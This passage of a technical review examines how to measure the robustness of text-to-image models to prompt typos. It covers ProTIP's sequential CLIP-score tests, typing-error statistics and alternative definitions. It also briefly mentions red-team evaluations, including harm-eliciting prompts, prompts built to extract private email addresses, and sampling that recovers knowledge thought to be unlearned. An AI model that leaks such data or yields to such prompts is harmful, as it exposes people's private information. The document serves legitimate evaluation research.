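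Rauba and colleagues offer a partial solution. They sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed prompt, then compute the similarity in meaning between pairs of original answers and between original answers and answers to the changed prompt. A divergence between these two sets of similarities measures the size of the effect. To get a p-value, they shuffle the answers between the prompts many times and estimate how large the divergence would be by chance. Because they report both numbers, a reader can recognise a shift that is statistically significant but too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues' survey also concludes that robustness for text-to-image models needs a better definition, partly because the starting noise alone can cause bad pictures from an unchanged prompt.

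### Outputs within a distance r

Researchers working on an older kind of generative model had already run into the equality problem. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, adds random noise to the code, and reconstructs the image from it. (Stable Diffusion's decoder comes from a network of this type.) Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, observe that any change to the input changes the reconstruction, and that there is no sudden step comparable to a new label. So they gave up on unchanged outputs and asked for similar ones. A model f is r-robust to a perturbation δ if

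Pr(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ½,

that is, if the output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the original output. They note that any other threshold m can replace the ½, which leaves an acceptable risk of 1 − m. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, make this second number part of the name and speak of (r, ε)-robustness, where the probability must exceed ε.

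The probability in this definition comes from the model's own noise. The perturbation δ is not random at all. Both groups go on to look for a margin, a distance within which every perturbation satisfies the condition, including the worst. So despite the probability in its definition, r-robustness leads to a worst-case guarantee. For small perturbations, Camuto and colleagues show that the margin is at least about

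σ Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖,

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the noise in the code, p is the probability that the reconstruction of the unperturbed image is within r, and ‖J‖ measures how strongly the code reacts to changes in the image. Apart from ‖J‖, this is the certified radius from randomized smoothing, and the proof uses the same argument about a worst possible flat boundary. The difference is that the noise is already part of the model, so nobody has to add it.

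Barrett and colleagues obtain a margin that holds for every input and that the designer can fix before training. They limit how much the encoder and the decoder can magnify distances, by factors of at most b and a. If the noise in the code has fixed standard deviations σ, one of their bounds on the margin is

(1/b) √((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²).

With a = b = r = 5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, it comes to 0.14. Halving both factors to 2.5 raises it about fourfold, to 0.56, which shows why the training method focuses on these factors.

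The tolerance r solves the problem of exact equality, but the definition is hard to transfer to text-to-image models. Camuto and colleagues first require that most outputs for the unperturbed input lie within r, and only then consider perturbations. An autoencoder reconstructs one photograph, so its outputs for the same input are much alike. With the dog prompt, however, the dog may face left in one picture and right in the next. If r is a distance between pixel values, an r large enough to cover this variety would also cover many wrong pictures.

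Even with a distance based on content, comparing individual outputs mixes the effect of a typo with the variety the model had anyway. Suppose a model draws a poodle, a labrador or a terrier equally often, with or without the typo. If two pictures count as close only when they show the same breed, two independently generated pictures are close a third of the time. The model then fails the test for r-robustness, although the typo did not change its output distribution.

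### Outputs that meet a requirement

A third approach specifies a property that a good output should have and measures how often random prompts lead to outputs with that property, without comparing them to the original output. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such requirements for language models and for models that handle both text and images. For example, one can require that a response to a random harm-eliciting prompt be safe with a probability of at least 0.99.

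A *Lumos* program has two main ingredients, a rule for generating random prompts and a judge J, which is a tool that returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if not. The quantity of interest is

p = Σ Pr(x′) Pr(J(Y) = 1 | X = x′).

The program draws N independent prompts, runs the model on each, counts the acceptable outputs and computes a confidence interval for p. Users may give the prompts any non-negative weights. The program converts these into probabilities when it samples, so the division missing from the *ProTIP* formula does not affect the estimate. The judge's verdict on each output must not depend on earlier cases, or the samples would not be independent.

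The properties can be fairly elaborate. One program generates conversations of three related questions about dangerous topics and counts a conversation as acceptable only if all three answers are safe. In another test, Chaudhary and colleagues had the image-reading model Qwen-VL advise a self-driving car on right turns in the rain and found that its responses were wrong and unsafe with a probability of at least 90%. In a third, the language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address when the prompts came from a distribution designed to extract one.

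Robustness can also be measured for a single prompt, without averaging over prompts. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) fix the prompt and estimate an upper limit on the probability that a randomly sampled answer reveals information it should not. They studied models whose developers had tried to remove certain knowledge. The removal seemed to have worked when the model always chose the most likely next word, but random sampling brought back much of the information. If that information is a password, a small fraction of answers that leak it can be as serious as a large one, and testing one answer per prompt would probably miss the leak.

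Checking a requirement also takes fewer pictures than detecting a change in a distribution. One picture per random prompt is enough to estimate p for an image model, because each picture is a yes-or-no trial with probability p of success. In *ProTIP*, one picture gives almost no evidence of whether the distribution has changed, so testing 400 typos with 60 pictures each could take 24,000 pictures instead of 400.

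### When a typo changes the grass but not the dog

The toy prompt shows how much the results can differ between the three definitions. Suppose the model always draws the white dog, the red ball and the grass when the prompt is spelled correctly or contains "whote", "daog" or "bll". With "garss", every picture still has the dog and the ball, but only 20% have grass and the rest have sand. For r-robustness, let the distance between two pictures be the number of these three items present in one and missing from the other. The last column gives the average over the four valid typos, weighted by their probabilities, except for r-robustness, where it gives the total weight of the typos that pass.

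| Criterion | Result for "garss" | Over the four typos |
|---|---|---|
| Same output distribution | changed | 0.78 |
| r-robustness with r = 0 | fails (close in 20% of cases) | 0.78 |
| r-robustness with r = 1 | passes (close in 100%) | 1.00 |
| Requirement: a white dog | met in 100% of pictures | 1.00 |
| Requirement: dog, ball and grass | met in 20% of pictures | 0.82 |

Depending on the criterion, this model is either perfectly robust or fails on more than a fifth of typos. Someone who needs a picture of a dog to cut out and paste elsewhere has no reason to care about the sand, but an illustrator who asked for a lawn does. The choice of which changes matter is explicit in the requirement, while in r-robustness it is implicit in the distance and the value of r. Equality of distributions allows no such choice, so the sand counts as much as a missing dog would.

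The last row differs from the first because a requirement gives the model partial credit for the fifth of "garss" pictures that still have everything the prompt mentions. Scoring this way seems closer to what a user experiences than the 0.78, since the user gets a single picture rather than a distribution.

Requirement scores do not separate failures caused by typos from failures with other causes. A model that never draws the ball scores 0 on the full requirement, even if typos make no difference to its pictures. The obvious remedy is to measure the requirement for the original prompt as well and report the difference, here 1.00 − 0.82 = 0.18. This difference can still hide the effects of typos, because one that improves the pictures can cancel out another that ruins them. Someone also has to write a requirement for every prompt and find a judge that reliably recognises, say, a red ball.

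In practice, *ProTIP* is closer to this last approach than its definition suggests. Its test scores every picture by how well it fits the original prompt, then checks whether the scores have dropped, so the prompt serves as the requirement. If a typo made the model draw labradors instead of poodles, the output distribution would be different, but both would fit the prompt's description of a white dog, so the test would probably count the typo as harmless. In the sand example, the scores should fall because the prompt mentions green grass, but whether the test detects the drop depends on how much weight CLIP gives to the grass.

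## Choosing how prompts are randomly altered

The toy example used typos with invented probabilities. A real test needs a rule that generates the typos, and the choice of rule can change a model's score because R_M weights each changed prompt by its probability Pr(x′). *ProTIP* can work with any random text generator, but its experiments use one that makes small spelling mistakes.

### Five edits and a rate

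The tester first sets the perturbation rate, the share of words to change. Zhang and colleagues used 10% and 20%, and the measured scores are lower at 20%. In the 12-word dog prompt, these rates misspell about one and two words. The program then picks one of five edits at random, all from TextAttack, an open-source library of text perturbations. It applies the edit at a random place in a word and repeats this until it reaches the chosen rate. *Probabilistic Robustness Verification on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the supplement to *ProTIP*, gives an example of each edit.

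| Edit | What it does | Example | Different results for the dog prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | adds a random letter | dog → daog | 1,337 |
| Substitute | replaces a letter with a random one | red → rad | 1,025 |
| Swap | exchanges two letters | grass → garss | 26 |
| Delete | removes a letter | ball → bll | 38 |
| Keyboard error | replaces a letter with one from a nearby key | white → whote | included in the 1,025 |

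The last column assumes one edit, with swaps only between neighbouring letters and insertions also allowed at either end of a word. Deleting each of the 41 letters in turn gives only 38 different results, because removing either "l" from "ball" gives "bal", and the same happens in "green" and "grass".

In total, one edit can turn the dog prompt into 2,426 others. Zhang and colleagues write that the true score can never be known because finding it would mean testing every altered prompt. They accept that a tester could list them all in extreme cases, such as a one-word prompt. This seems too pessimistic for short prompts at the 10% rate, since making 60 pictures for each of the 2,426 prompts would produce about 146,000. At the 20% rate, where two words each get the same kind of edit, there are about 1.3 million prompts, too many to test in full.

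The program also rejects duplicates, which changes the distribution of typos for short prompts. If all five edits are equally likely, swaps and deletions should make up 40% of the typos. But the dog prompt has only 64 different swaps and deletions, so they can make up at most 16% of a sample of 400 different typos, the number Zhang and colleagues tested in one experiment. Counting repeated typos and reusing their earlier verdicts would preserve the intended weights without requiring new pictures.

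### What a different mix does to the score

Suppose a model's output is unchanged for 75% of insertions, 74% of substitutions, 78% of swaps, 77% of deletions and 94% of keyboard errors. These numbers are invented. With equal weights, the score R is their average, 0.796. Now give keyboard errors twice the weight of each other edit, so that they make up a third of all typos instead of a fifth. If K is the share of harmless keyboard errors, the new score is

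R′ = R + (K − R)/6 = 0.796 + (0.94 − 0.796)/6 = 0.820.

The same model's score now exceeds the 0.8 required in *ProTIP*'s experiments, though it fell short before. Wang and colleagues use the general result that the score can change by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of perturbations. Here the change is at most 1/3 − 1/5, or 0.133, for any model.

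The score also depends on how the word containing the typo is chosen. Suppose typos in "a", "with", "on" and "the" never change the pictures, while 30% of typos in the other words do. If every word is equally likely to contain the typo, the score is 0.825. If every letter is equally likely, the longer words receive more typos and the score drops to 0.780.

### When one letter changes the meaning

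Some typos change the meaning of a prompt. At least a dozen of the 100 ways to replace one letter in "ball" give another English word, including "bell", "bull" and "wall". *ProTIP* sets a threshold γ on CLIP text similarity, which is meant to exclude such cases. Zhang and colleagues point to PerturbScore for choosing γ. This 2023 method estimates how far an embedding can move before the meaning changes.

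This filter only works if typos that change the meaning move the embedding further than typos that don't, which is doubtful. "A red bell" is an ordinary phrase, while "a white daog" contains fragments that rarely appeared together in the encoder's training data. The filter could well reject the harmless misspelling and accept "a red bell", in which case a model would be marked down for correctly drawing a bell. In Tran and Rossetto's search experiments, synonyms changed CLIP's rankings more than typos did, which is another reason not to treat distance in CLIP's space as a measure of meaning.

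A more serious problem is circularity, because the filter may discard the typos that break the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives the prompt only through a CLIP text encoder. When a typo shifts the encoder's embedding, that shift can both spoil the picture and push the similarity below γ. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 random typos are harmful, so the score without a filter is 0.80. If the filter rejects 120 of the harmful typos and 30 of the harmless ones, 770 of the remaining 850 are harmless and the score rises to 0.91.

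Raising γ makes this worse. As γ approaches 1, the only prompts left are those whose embeddings have hardly moved, and almost any model will look robust. A classifier also looks more robust in a smaller norm ball, but that ball is defined by distance between pixels, whereas this filter measures closeness with an encoder much like the one under test. The filter may also skew comparisons between models, because a CLIP filter removes typos that shift CLIP's embeddings too far, which should help a model that encodes prompts with CLIP more than one that uses Qwen or T5.

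Judging the model fairly still requires a filter, but the filter doesn't have to use CLIP. One option is Abad Rocamora and colleagues' rule against edits that create a new English word, although it would also exclude *ProTIP*'s own example "rad". Another is an encoder with different weaknesses. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* compares BERT, a language model that reads tokens, with PIXEL, which reads text as an image. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's input became almost 30% longer as familiar words broke into fragments, and BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy on a film-review sentiment test, while PIXEL lost 3.5%. An encoder like PIXEL might be less likely to reject a prompt just because it contains a misspelling, but it might also miss a change in meaning when two words look alike, such as "ball" and "bell".

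If the aim is to predict what users experience, it may be better not to filter the altered prompts. Someone who wants a ball but accidentally types "bell" gets the wrong picture, even though the model followed the prompt. Reporting the score with and without the filter, and the number of rejected prompts, would answer both questions.

### How people actually mistype

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) recorded 168,960 volunteers as they each copied 15 English sentences on a physical keyboard. After the volunteers had corrected their own mistakes, an average of 1.17% of characters were still wrong. With words as short as those in the dog prompt, that means about 5% of words contain an error, which is half the lower rate used in *ProTIP*.

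If errors were independent, about 54% of typed copies of the dog prompt would contain no mistake, 33% would contain one and 12% more than one. *ProTIP* always adds a typo, so its score applies only to mistyped prompts. With a score of 0.8, typing errors would spoil 20% of mistyped prompts, or roughly 9% of all prompts.

Dhakal and colleagues analysed the mistakes of 783 of the volunteers in more detail, including errors they corrected. For comparison, *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing* (Grudin, 1983) classified the errors of six professional typists and a group of high-school beginners. The table converts the first study's error rates into shares and assumes that *ProTIP* picks each of its five edits equally often.

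| Error | *ProTIP* | Dhakal and colleagues | Grudin, professionals | Grudin, beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 40% | 53% | 4–69% | 75% |
| Missing letter | 20% | 26% | 5–21% | 4% |
| Extra letter | 20% | 21% | 17–75% | 9% |
| Swapped letters | 20% | no separate category | 3–11% | 4% |

*ProTIP*'s mix matches the large study fairly well, though it contains too many swaps. More importantly, no single mix is right for everyone, since Grudin's ranges include one professional who made mostly substitutions and another who made mostly insertions.

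Which wrong letter a typist hits is less random than how often errors occur. Grudin reanalysed a 1928 collection of 60,000 errors, in which 43% of the wrong letters came from the next key in the same row and 15% from the next key in the same column. Another 10% came from the mirror-image key, which the same finger of the other hand would press. A purely random substitution hits a neighbour in the same row at most 8% of the time. *ProTIP* also includes keyboard errors, however, so slightly more than half of its wrong letters come from nearby keys, close to the combined 58% for neighbouring keys in the 1928 collection.

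Its insertions are less realistic. Grudin examined a sample of the professionals' extra letters on video, and most came from one finger hitting two keys at once. That could produce "doig", since "i" is next to "o", but is unlikely to produce "daog". Real errors also tend not to create letter combinations that English doesn't use. Beginners typed "d" instead of "k" 46 times in the words "stroking", "think" and "know", but only one of these errors was "dnow". Real typos may therefore give a text encoder more familiar fragments than random letters do.

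Some evidence suggests that this choice matters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MulTypo, a typo generator that imitates typing. It replaces a letter only with one on a neighbouring key and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. A word's probability of receiving a typo is proportional to the square root of its length, and typos are more likely at later positions within a word. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, because changing "three" would change the task.

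At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. In English, they judged an average of 10 of the 15 sentences from MulTypo to be natural, compared with 4.79 of 15 from a generator that made the same four kinds of edit without accounting for keyboard layout.

The same language model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, was then tested with typos from both generators. On school mathematics problems with a typo rate of 40%, it scored 42.7 with MulTypo, 26.0 with the random edits and 36.2 with typos from Wikipedia's edit history. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had seen similar human errors in its training data. On an easier task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the choice of generator made hardly any difference. If image models behave like Gemma did on the mathematics problems, random edits make them look less robust than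 they would be with real users, but generating an image may well be more like the easier task.

None of these typing data come from people writing prompts. Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers were mostly young visitors to a typing-test website, and they copied sentences, so the data don't show the mistakes people make when they don't know how to spell a word like "giraffe". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that MulTypo ignores touchscreens. On a phone, autocorrect may turn a typo into a different real word, which is the kind of change *ProTIP*'s filter is meant to remove.

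### When nobody knows the distribution

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a measure for such cases, non-parametric probabilistic robustness. Instead of choosing one perturbation distribution, the tester specifies a set P of distributions that seem possible and reports the lowest score that any of them gives. For a classifier f and an image x with the correct label y,

R_NP(x) = inf over ω in P of Pr(f(x + ε) = y), with ε drawn from ω.

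This measure is ordinary probabilistic robustness if P contains a single distribution, and worst-case robustness if P contains every distribution inside the norm ball. It is useful only between these extremes, so the tester still has to choose P, but this is a less specific choice than picking one distribution.

To search for the lowest score, Wang and colleagues use mixtures of K normal distributions, with K up to 12. A small neural network sets the weights, means and covariances of the mixture, and in most versions it can adapt them to the image or its label. The program draws noise from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image and limits it to the permitted range. Gradient descent then adjusts the small network, but not the classifier, so that the noise reduces the classifier's margin, which is the gap between its score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one.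 They then compute the estimate by applying fresh noise to test images.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by at most 16/255. It counts only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

| Network | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.28% | 97.21% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.42% | 94.94% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
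| WideResNet-50 | 94.20% | 96.25% | 81.32% | 0.01% |
| VGG16 | 89.08% | 93.36% | 74.53% | 0.00% |

Learned noise changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. ResNet-18 is the most robust of the four under Gaussian noise but only third under learned noise. The gap between scores under fixed and learned noise is larger on harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ResNet-18 scored 92.26% under Gaussian noise and 53.20% under learned noise.

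Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, which is true compared with fixed noise. But the quantity being estimated is the lowest score in P, and an imperfect search can only overestimate it. Their results suggest that the search often misses the lowest score. For ResNet-18, the estimate fell from 78.59% with three components to 73.11% with twelve, with no sign of levelling off. Noise that adapts to the image should be able to lower the score at least as much as noise that ignores it, yet with seven components the score was 84.17% with adaptive noise and 73.25% with non-adaptive noise. For ResNet-50, a search based on image features from the smaller ResNet-18 found noise that lowered the score to 80.12%, well below the 86.84% in the table. The method removes the need to assume a distribution, but its result depends on how thoroughly the tester searches.

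This search cannot be applied directly to typos. It adds small numbers to pixels and follows gradients, and neither is possible with letters. For prompts, a simpler version would keep *ProTIP*'s five edits and search only over their weights. Suppose the tester believes that each edit makes up between 10% and 40% of real typos. With the invented numbers from earlier, the lowest score comes from giving the most weight to the most harmful edits, 40% to substitutions and 30% to insertions, and 10% to each of the others:

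0.4 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (0.78 + 0.77 + 0.94) = 0.770.

The model would therefore miss the 0.8 requirement under some plausible mix of typos, even though it passes when keyboard errors count double. The tester needs no gradients and could base the limits on the weights on typing studies. For example, Grudin's figures would support a range of about 3% to 11% for swaps. The tester does need a larger sample, because each type of edit requires a separate estimate of the share of harmless typos. Estimating all five shares as precisely as *ProTIP* estimates its single score takes about five times as many typos.

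## Deciding whether a changed prompt changed the images

Once the tester has a typo, they must decide whether it is an adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues score each image by how well it matches the original prompt, then test whether the typo lowered the scores. This is a sensible way to find typos that do obvious damage. But R_M is the share of typos that do no damage, and failing to detect damage is much weaker evidence than detecting it.

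### One number per picture

The number is the CLIP score,

CLIPScore(x, y) = max(100 · cos(T(x), V(y)), 0),

where T and V are CLIP's encoders for text and images. A cosine similarity of 0.31 gives a score of 31. To test "daog", the tester generates one set of pictures from the correct dog prompt and another from the misspelled one, and scores both sets against the correct prompt. The misspelled text plays no part in the scoring, because the question is whether the user still gets the intended picture.

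Zhang and colleagues use a single number because standard tests for comparing two samples work poorly on data with as many dimensions as an image. Their test has two hypotheses:

- H₀: the two sets of scores do not differ.
- H₁: the scores from the misspelled prompt are lower.

If the test rejects H₀, the typo is an adversarial example and the indicator I(x′) is 0; otherwise, I(x′) is 1. The test is one-sided, so a typo that raises the scores counts as harmless. Zhang and colleagues allow any suitable test, such as a t-test, which compares averages, or a u-test, which compares ranks and does not need normally distributed scores. Either can miss a typo that makes some pictures better and others worse.

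It might seem simpler to compare the two average scores without a test. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measures robustness as

(1 − |C − C′| / C) × 100%,

where C and C′ are the CLIP scores before and after the perturbation. A rise from 31 to 32 lowers this measure as much as a fall from 31 to 30, and both give 96.8%. Chance lowers it too. If the scores average 31 with a standard deviation of 2, two sets of 12 pictures from the same prompt typically differ by about 0.65, so even a perfect model would get only about 98%.

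### Five looks at the pictures

Generating images takes a lot of computation, so ProTIP generates them in batches and stops once the result is reasonably clear. Statisticians call this sequential analysis, and each analysis of the data so far is a "look". The code that Zhang and colleagues released allows up to five looks, each adding 12 images per prompt.

Each look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of Lakens's online statistics textbook, cites a calculation that five looks at the usual 5% level raise the overall rate of false alarms to 14.2%, and that 100 looks raise it to 37.4%. Using a stricter level at each look keeps the overall rate down. ProTIP uses Pocock-type spending, which spreads the permitted errors fairly evenly over the looks instead of saving most of them for the last. The levels run from 1.48% at the first look to 1.92% at the fifth.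 They add up to more than 5%, but the overall rate is still 5% because each look reuses the earlier pictures, so false alarms at different looks tend to coincide.

The test can also stop for futility, when more pictures are unlikely to reveal a drop. This saves work but misses some real effects. ProTIP allows the test to miss 30% of typos that lower the average score by half a standard deviation, and again spreads this allowance over the looks.

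At each look, the test compares the two averages using

z = (average for the original − average for the typo) / (s √(2/n)),

where n is the number of pictures per prompt so far and s is the standard deviation of the scores. The table gives the boundaries from ProTIP's supplement, *Probabilistic Robustness Verification on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, with the numbers of pictures rounded to whole batches. The last two columns show how many tests have finished by each look.

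| Look | Pictures per prompt | Adversarial if z is above | Harmless if z is below | Finished, if the typo has no effect | Finished, if it lowers scores by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.176 | −0.145 | 46% | 25% |
| 2 | 24 | 2.144 | 0.511 | 75% | 52% |
| 3 | 36 | 2.113 | 1.027 | 91% | 74% |
| 4 | 48 | 2.090 | 1.497 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 60 | 2.071 | 2.071 | 100% | 100% |

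Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2. After the first batch, the pictures for the correct prompt average 31.0 and those for "daog" average 30.2. Then z = 0.8 / (2√(2/12)) = 0.98, which lies between −0.145 and 2.176, so the tester generates another batch. With 24 pictures per prompt, three things can happen:

- If the gap has grown to 1.3, z is 2.25. This is above 2.144, so "daog" is an adversarial example.
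- If the gap has shrunk to 0.2, z is 0.35. This is below 0.511, so "daog" is harmless.
- If the gap is still 0.8, z is 1.39 and the tester needs a third batch.

(A t-test on so few pictures is slightly stricter. At the first look it requires a drop of 0.96 standard deviations, where the formula above gives 0.89.)

Anyone who reimplements the test should use the boundaries in the table. The main text of *ProTIP* instead describes comparing the p-value at each look with the cumulative error rate, which reaches 5% at the last look. This would push the false alarm rate above 5% unless enough tests stopped for futility before raising a false alarm.

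A test with a single look and the same error rates needs about 77 pictures for the two prompts together. The sequential test, which can stop early, needs an average of 45 if the typo has no effect and 61 if it lowers the scores by half a standard deviation, though it can need as many as 118. Comparing these averages with 118 instead of 77 overstates the saving from stopping early.

A drop of half a standard deviation in the average score can mean many spoiled pictures. Suppose a picture without the red ball scores 4 points lower than one with it, which is twice the standard deviation in the example. A typo then has to remove the ball from about 30% of pictures to lower the average by half a standard deviation, and even then the test classifies the typo as harmless 30% of the time.

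### How wrong verdicts change the score

Let R be the true share of harmless typos, and assume for the moment that every harmful typo lowers the scores by exactly half a standard deviation. The test passes 95% of the harmless typos and 30% of the harmful ones, so the expected measured share is

0.95R + 0.30(1 − R) = 0.30 + 0.65R.

| True share of harmless typos | Expected measured share |
|---|---|
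| 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.885 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.30 |

A model damaged by every typo therefore still scores 0.30. The measured share is too high when the true share is below about 0.86, and too low when it is above. The errors also shrink a true gap of 0.10 between two models to a measured gap of 0.065. On average, a model needs a true share of only 0.77 to reach the required 0.8.

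The 5% false-alarm rate is an upper limit. The design allows for a tester who continues after crossing the futility boundary, which produces some additional false alarms. ProTIP stops at that boundary, so a perfect model should score slightly more than 0.95.

The 30% miss rate, however, applies only to effects of half a standard deviation, and the test misses smaller ones more often. A single-look test with the same design misses about 71% of typos that lower the scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the sequential test should be similar. If every typo had an effect of this size, the true share would be 0 and the model would still score about 0.71. The tester can't correct the score by solving the formula for R, because real typos have effects of many sizes, in an unknown mix.

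With more pictures, the test misses fewer effects, which usually lowers the score. To miss only 5% of effects of half a standard deviation, a single-look test needs about 87 pictures per prompt instead of 38. The formula then becomes 0.05 + 0.90R, and a model with a true share of 0.80 scores 0.77 instead of 0.82. The same model, tested with the same typos, fails the 0.8 requirement it met before.

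### A failed search for damage is weak evidence

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, another chapter of Lakens's textbook, illustrates the underlying mistake with an invented study in which 15 people carry heavy boxes and 15 do not. Their average moods are 4.55 and 4.87, and the p-value is 0.42, so the researchers conclude that mood did not differ. But with so few people, the data are compatible with a difference of more than half a point, which the researchers would consider important. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the difference is statistically significant, and the researchers can also show it is smaller than half a point.

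An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester specifies the smallest effect that matters, θ, and assumes that the effect is at least that large until the data show otherwise. Only a drop in the CLIP score counts as damage, so ProTIP would need the one-sided version, a non-inferiority test:

- H₀: the typo lowers the average score by θ or more.
- H₁: it lowers the average score by less than θ, or not at all.

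With effects measured in standard deviations, the test rejects H₀ at the 5% level, and so accepts the typo as harmless, if

observed drop + 1.645 √(2/n) < θ.

For θ = 0.5 and 60 images per prompt, the observed drop must be less than 0.20, but ProTIP accepts drops of up to 0.385 in its final analysis.

In a sense, ProTIP already contains an equivalence test. *Sequential Analysis* explains that missing an effect in an ordinary test is the same error as wrongly declaring it absent in an equivalence test. So when ProTIP classifies a typo as harmless, we can read this as a finding that the drop is less than half a standard deviation. But ProTIP makes this finding for 30% of typos whose drop is exactly that large, while an equivalence test would normally allow an error rate of 5%.

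Adding pictures also affects the two kinds of test differently. Suppose a typo lowers the scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, and only drops of at least half a standard deviation matter. The table shows how often a single-look test at the 5% level would accept this typo as harmless.

| Pictures per prompt | Test for a difference | Non-inferiority test, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85% | 15% |
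| 60 | 61% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 80% |
| 1,000 | almost never | almost always |

The non-inferiority test gives testers a much better incentive, because generating too few pictures lowers the model's score. But it also penalizes good models when samples are small. With 60 pictures per prompt, a typo that has no effect passes only 86% of the time. It would be better to report undecided typos separately than to count them as adversarial examples.

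Whoever runs the test also has to choose and defend θ. A drop of half a standard deviation can mean that 30% of pictures lose the ball, so it is hard to argue that every smaller drop is unimportant. But a stricter margin needs many more pictures. With θ = 0.1, accepting 95% of typos that have no effect takes about 2,165 pictures per prompt, or 866,000 for 400 typos.

### Using the same original pictures for every typo

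Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they generate new pictures from the original prompt for each typo. Reusing one set for 400 typos would reduce the total from 48,000 pictures to 24,060 if every test ran to the last look.

But then the verdicts would not be independent, because if the 60 original pictures happened to score unusually well, every typo would look worse by comparison. The table shows this effect for a single-look test with 60 pictures per prompt. The standard error is the typical difference between the average of 60 scores and the long-run average.

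| Average score of the original pictures | False alarms | Missed drops of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| one standard error too low | 0.04% | 29% |
| exactly right | 1% | 6% |
| one standard error too high | 9% | 0.5% |
| two standard errors too high | 37% | 0.02% |

Over many repetitions of the whole experiment, the false alarm rate would still average 5%. But the tester runs the experiment only once, and chance variation in those 60 pictures biases all 400 verdicts in the same direction. Testing more typos does not remove this shared error, yet the bound ProTIP later puts on R_M assumes the verdicts are independent.

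A larger set of original pictures would solve most of the problem. Increasing the number of shared pictures from 60 to 1,000 lowers the correlation between the results for any two typos from 0.5 to about 0.06, and raises the total to only 25,000 pictures. The tester would have to recalculate the stopping boundaries, which assume two sets of equal size.

### Changes that the CLIP score misses

Even with perfect statistics, the test can give the wrong verdict if the CLIP score misses a change in the image. CLIP turns the whole prompt into one vector and the whole picture into another. According to *BindCLIP* (2026), these vectors need not preserve which attribute belongs to which object, or who does what to whom. Tran and Rossetto cite Winoground, a test made of paired captions that use the same words in a different order, with a picture for each caption. Models like CLIP match the captions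 to the pictures only slightly better than chance. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that the CLIP score can also stay misleadingly high when an image model swaps the colours of two subjects. If a typo turned a white dog with a red ball into a red dog with a white ball, the test might well classify the typo as harmless.

*SVG-Score* (2026) measured this insensitivity on vector graphics by keeping the picture and changing the caption. Reversing words such as "left" or changing the number of objects hardly affected the CLIP score, and changing the colours had a somewhat larger effect. But replacing the picture with a few coloured circles or a plain background lowered the score substantially.

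That last result is encouraging for ProTIP. A typo in "ball" seems most likely to make the ball disappear or turn into something else, and the CLIP score detects missing content better than wrong arrangements. The score should be less reliable for a typo in "two" or "behind".

The CLIP score is weakest at detecting changes in details that the prompt leaves open. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared fast image models with the slower models they replace. Both might draw good cars but tend to draw them in different colours when the prompt doesn't specify one. Changes in the CLIP score explained only 4.8% of the variation in these colour shifts. When the prompt specified a colour, the differences between the models shrank by 74% to 90%.

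A changed prompt could also change who is depicted without lowering the CLIP score. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) shows that replacing a letter with a lookalike from a non-Latin script can trigger cultural stereotypes in the images. If the prompt only asks for "a doctor", a doctor of any appearance matches it.

The CLIP score can also count a harmless change as harmful. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that CLIP scores plain pictures higher than detailed ones, because details that the text doesn't mention weaken the match. A typo that happened to produce more detailed pictures could therefore lower the score. The score may be close to useless for long prompts, since its choices between pairs of pictures were not reliably better than chance on the long prompts in *TIT-Score* (2025).

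Zhang and colleagues accept that the CLIP score is imperfect, but argue that it correlates well with human judgement, that other robustness studies use it, and that testers can replace it without changing the statistical method. They also see an advantage in scoring every picture against the text regardless of its style or background. This is fair if the user cares only about what the prompt mentions. However, scores from a replacement would not be comparable with the old ones, because half a standard deviation on another scale is a different amount of damage.

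### Other scores and other tests

The most direct replacement for the CLIP score is to ask questions about each picture. *LogicVal* (2026) describes one such method, Soft-TIFA, which splits the prompt into questions with known answers, such as whether the dog is white, and has a model that can interpret images answer them. Each question's score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a picture scores 0.95 for the white dog, 0.90 for the red ball and 0.10 for the green grass. The arithmetic mean is 0.65, while the geometric mean is 0.44, because a single low score reduces it more. Either mean could replace the CLIP score in ProTIP, though such scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so a u-test would be safer than a t-test.

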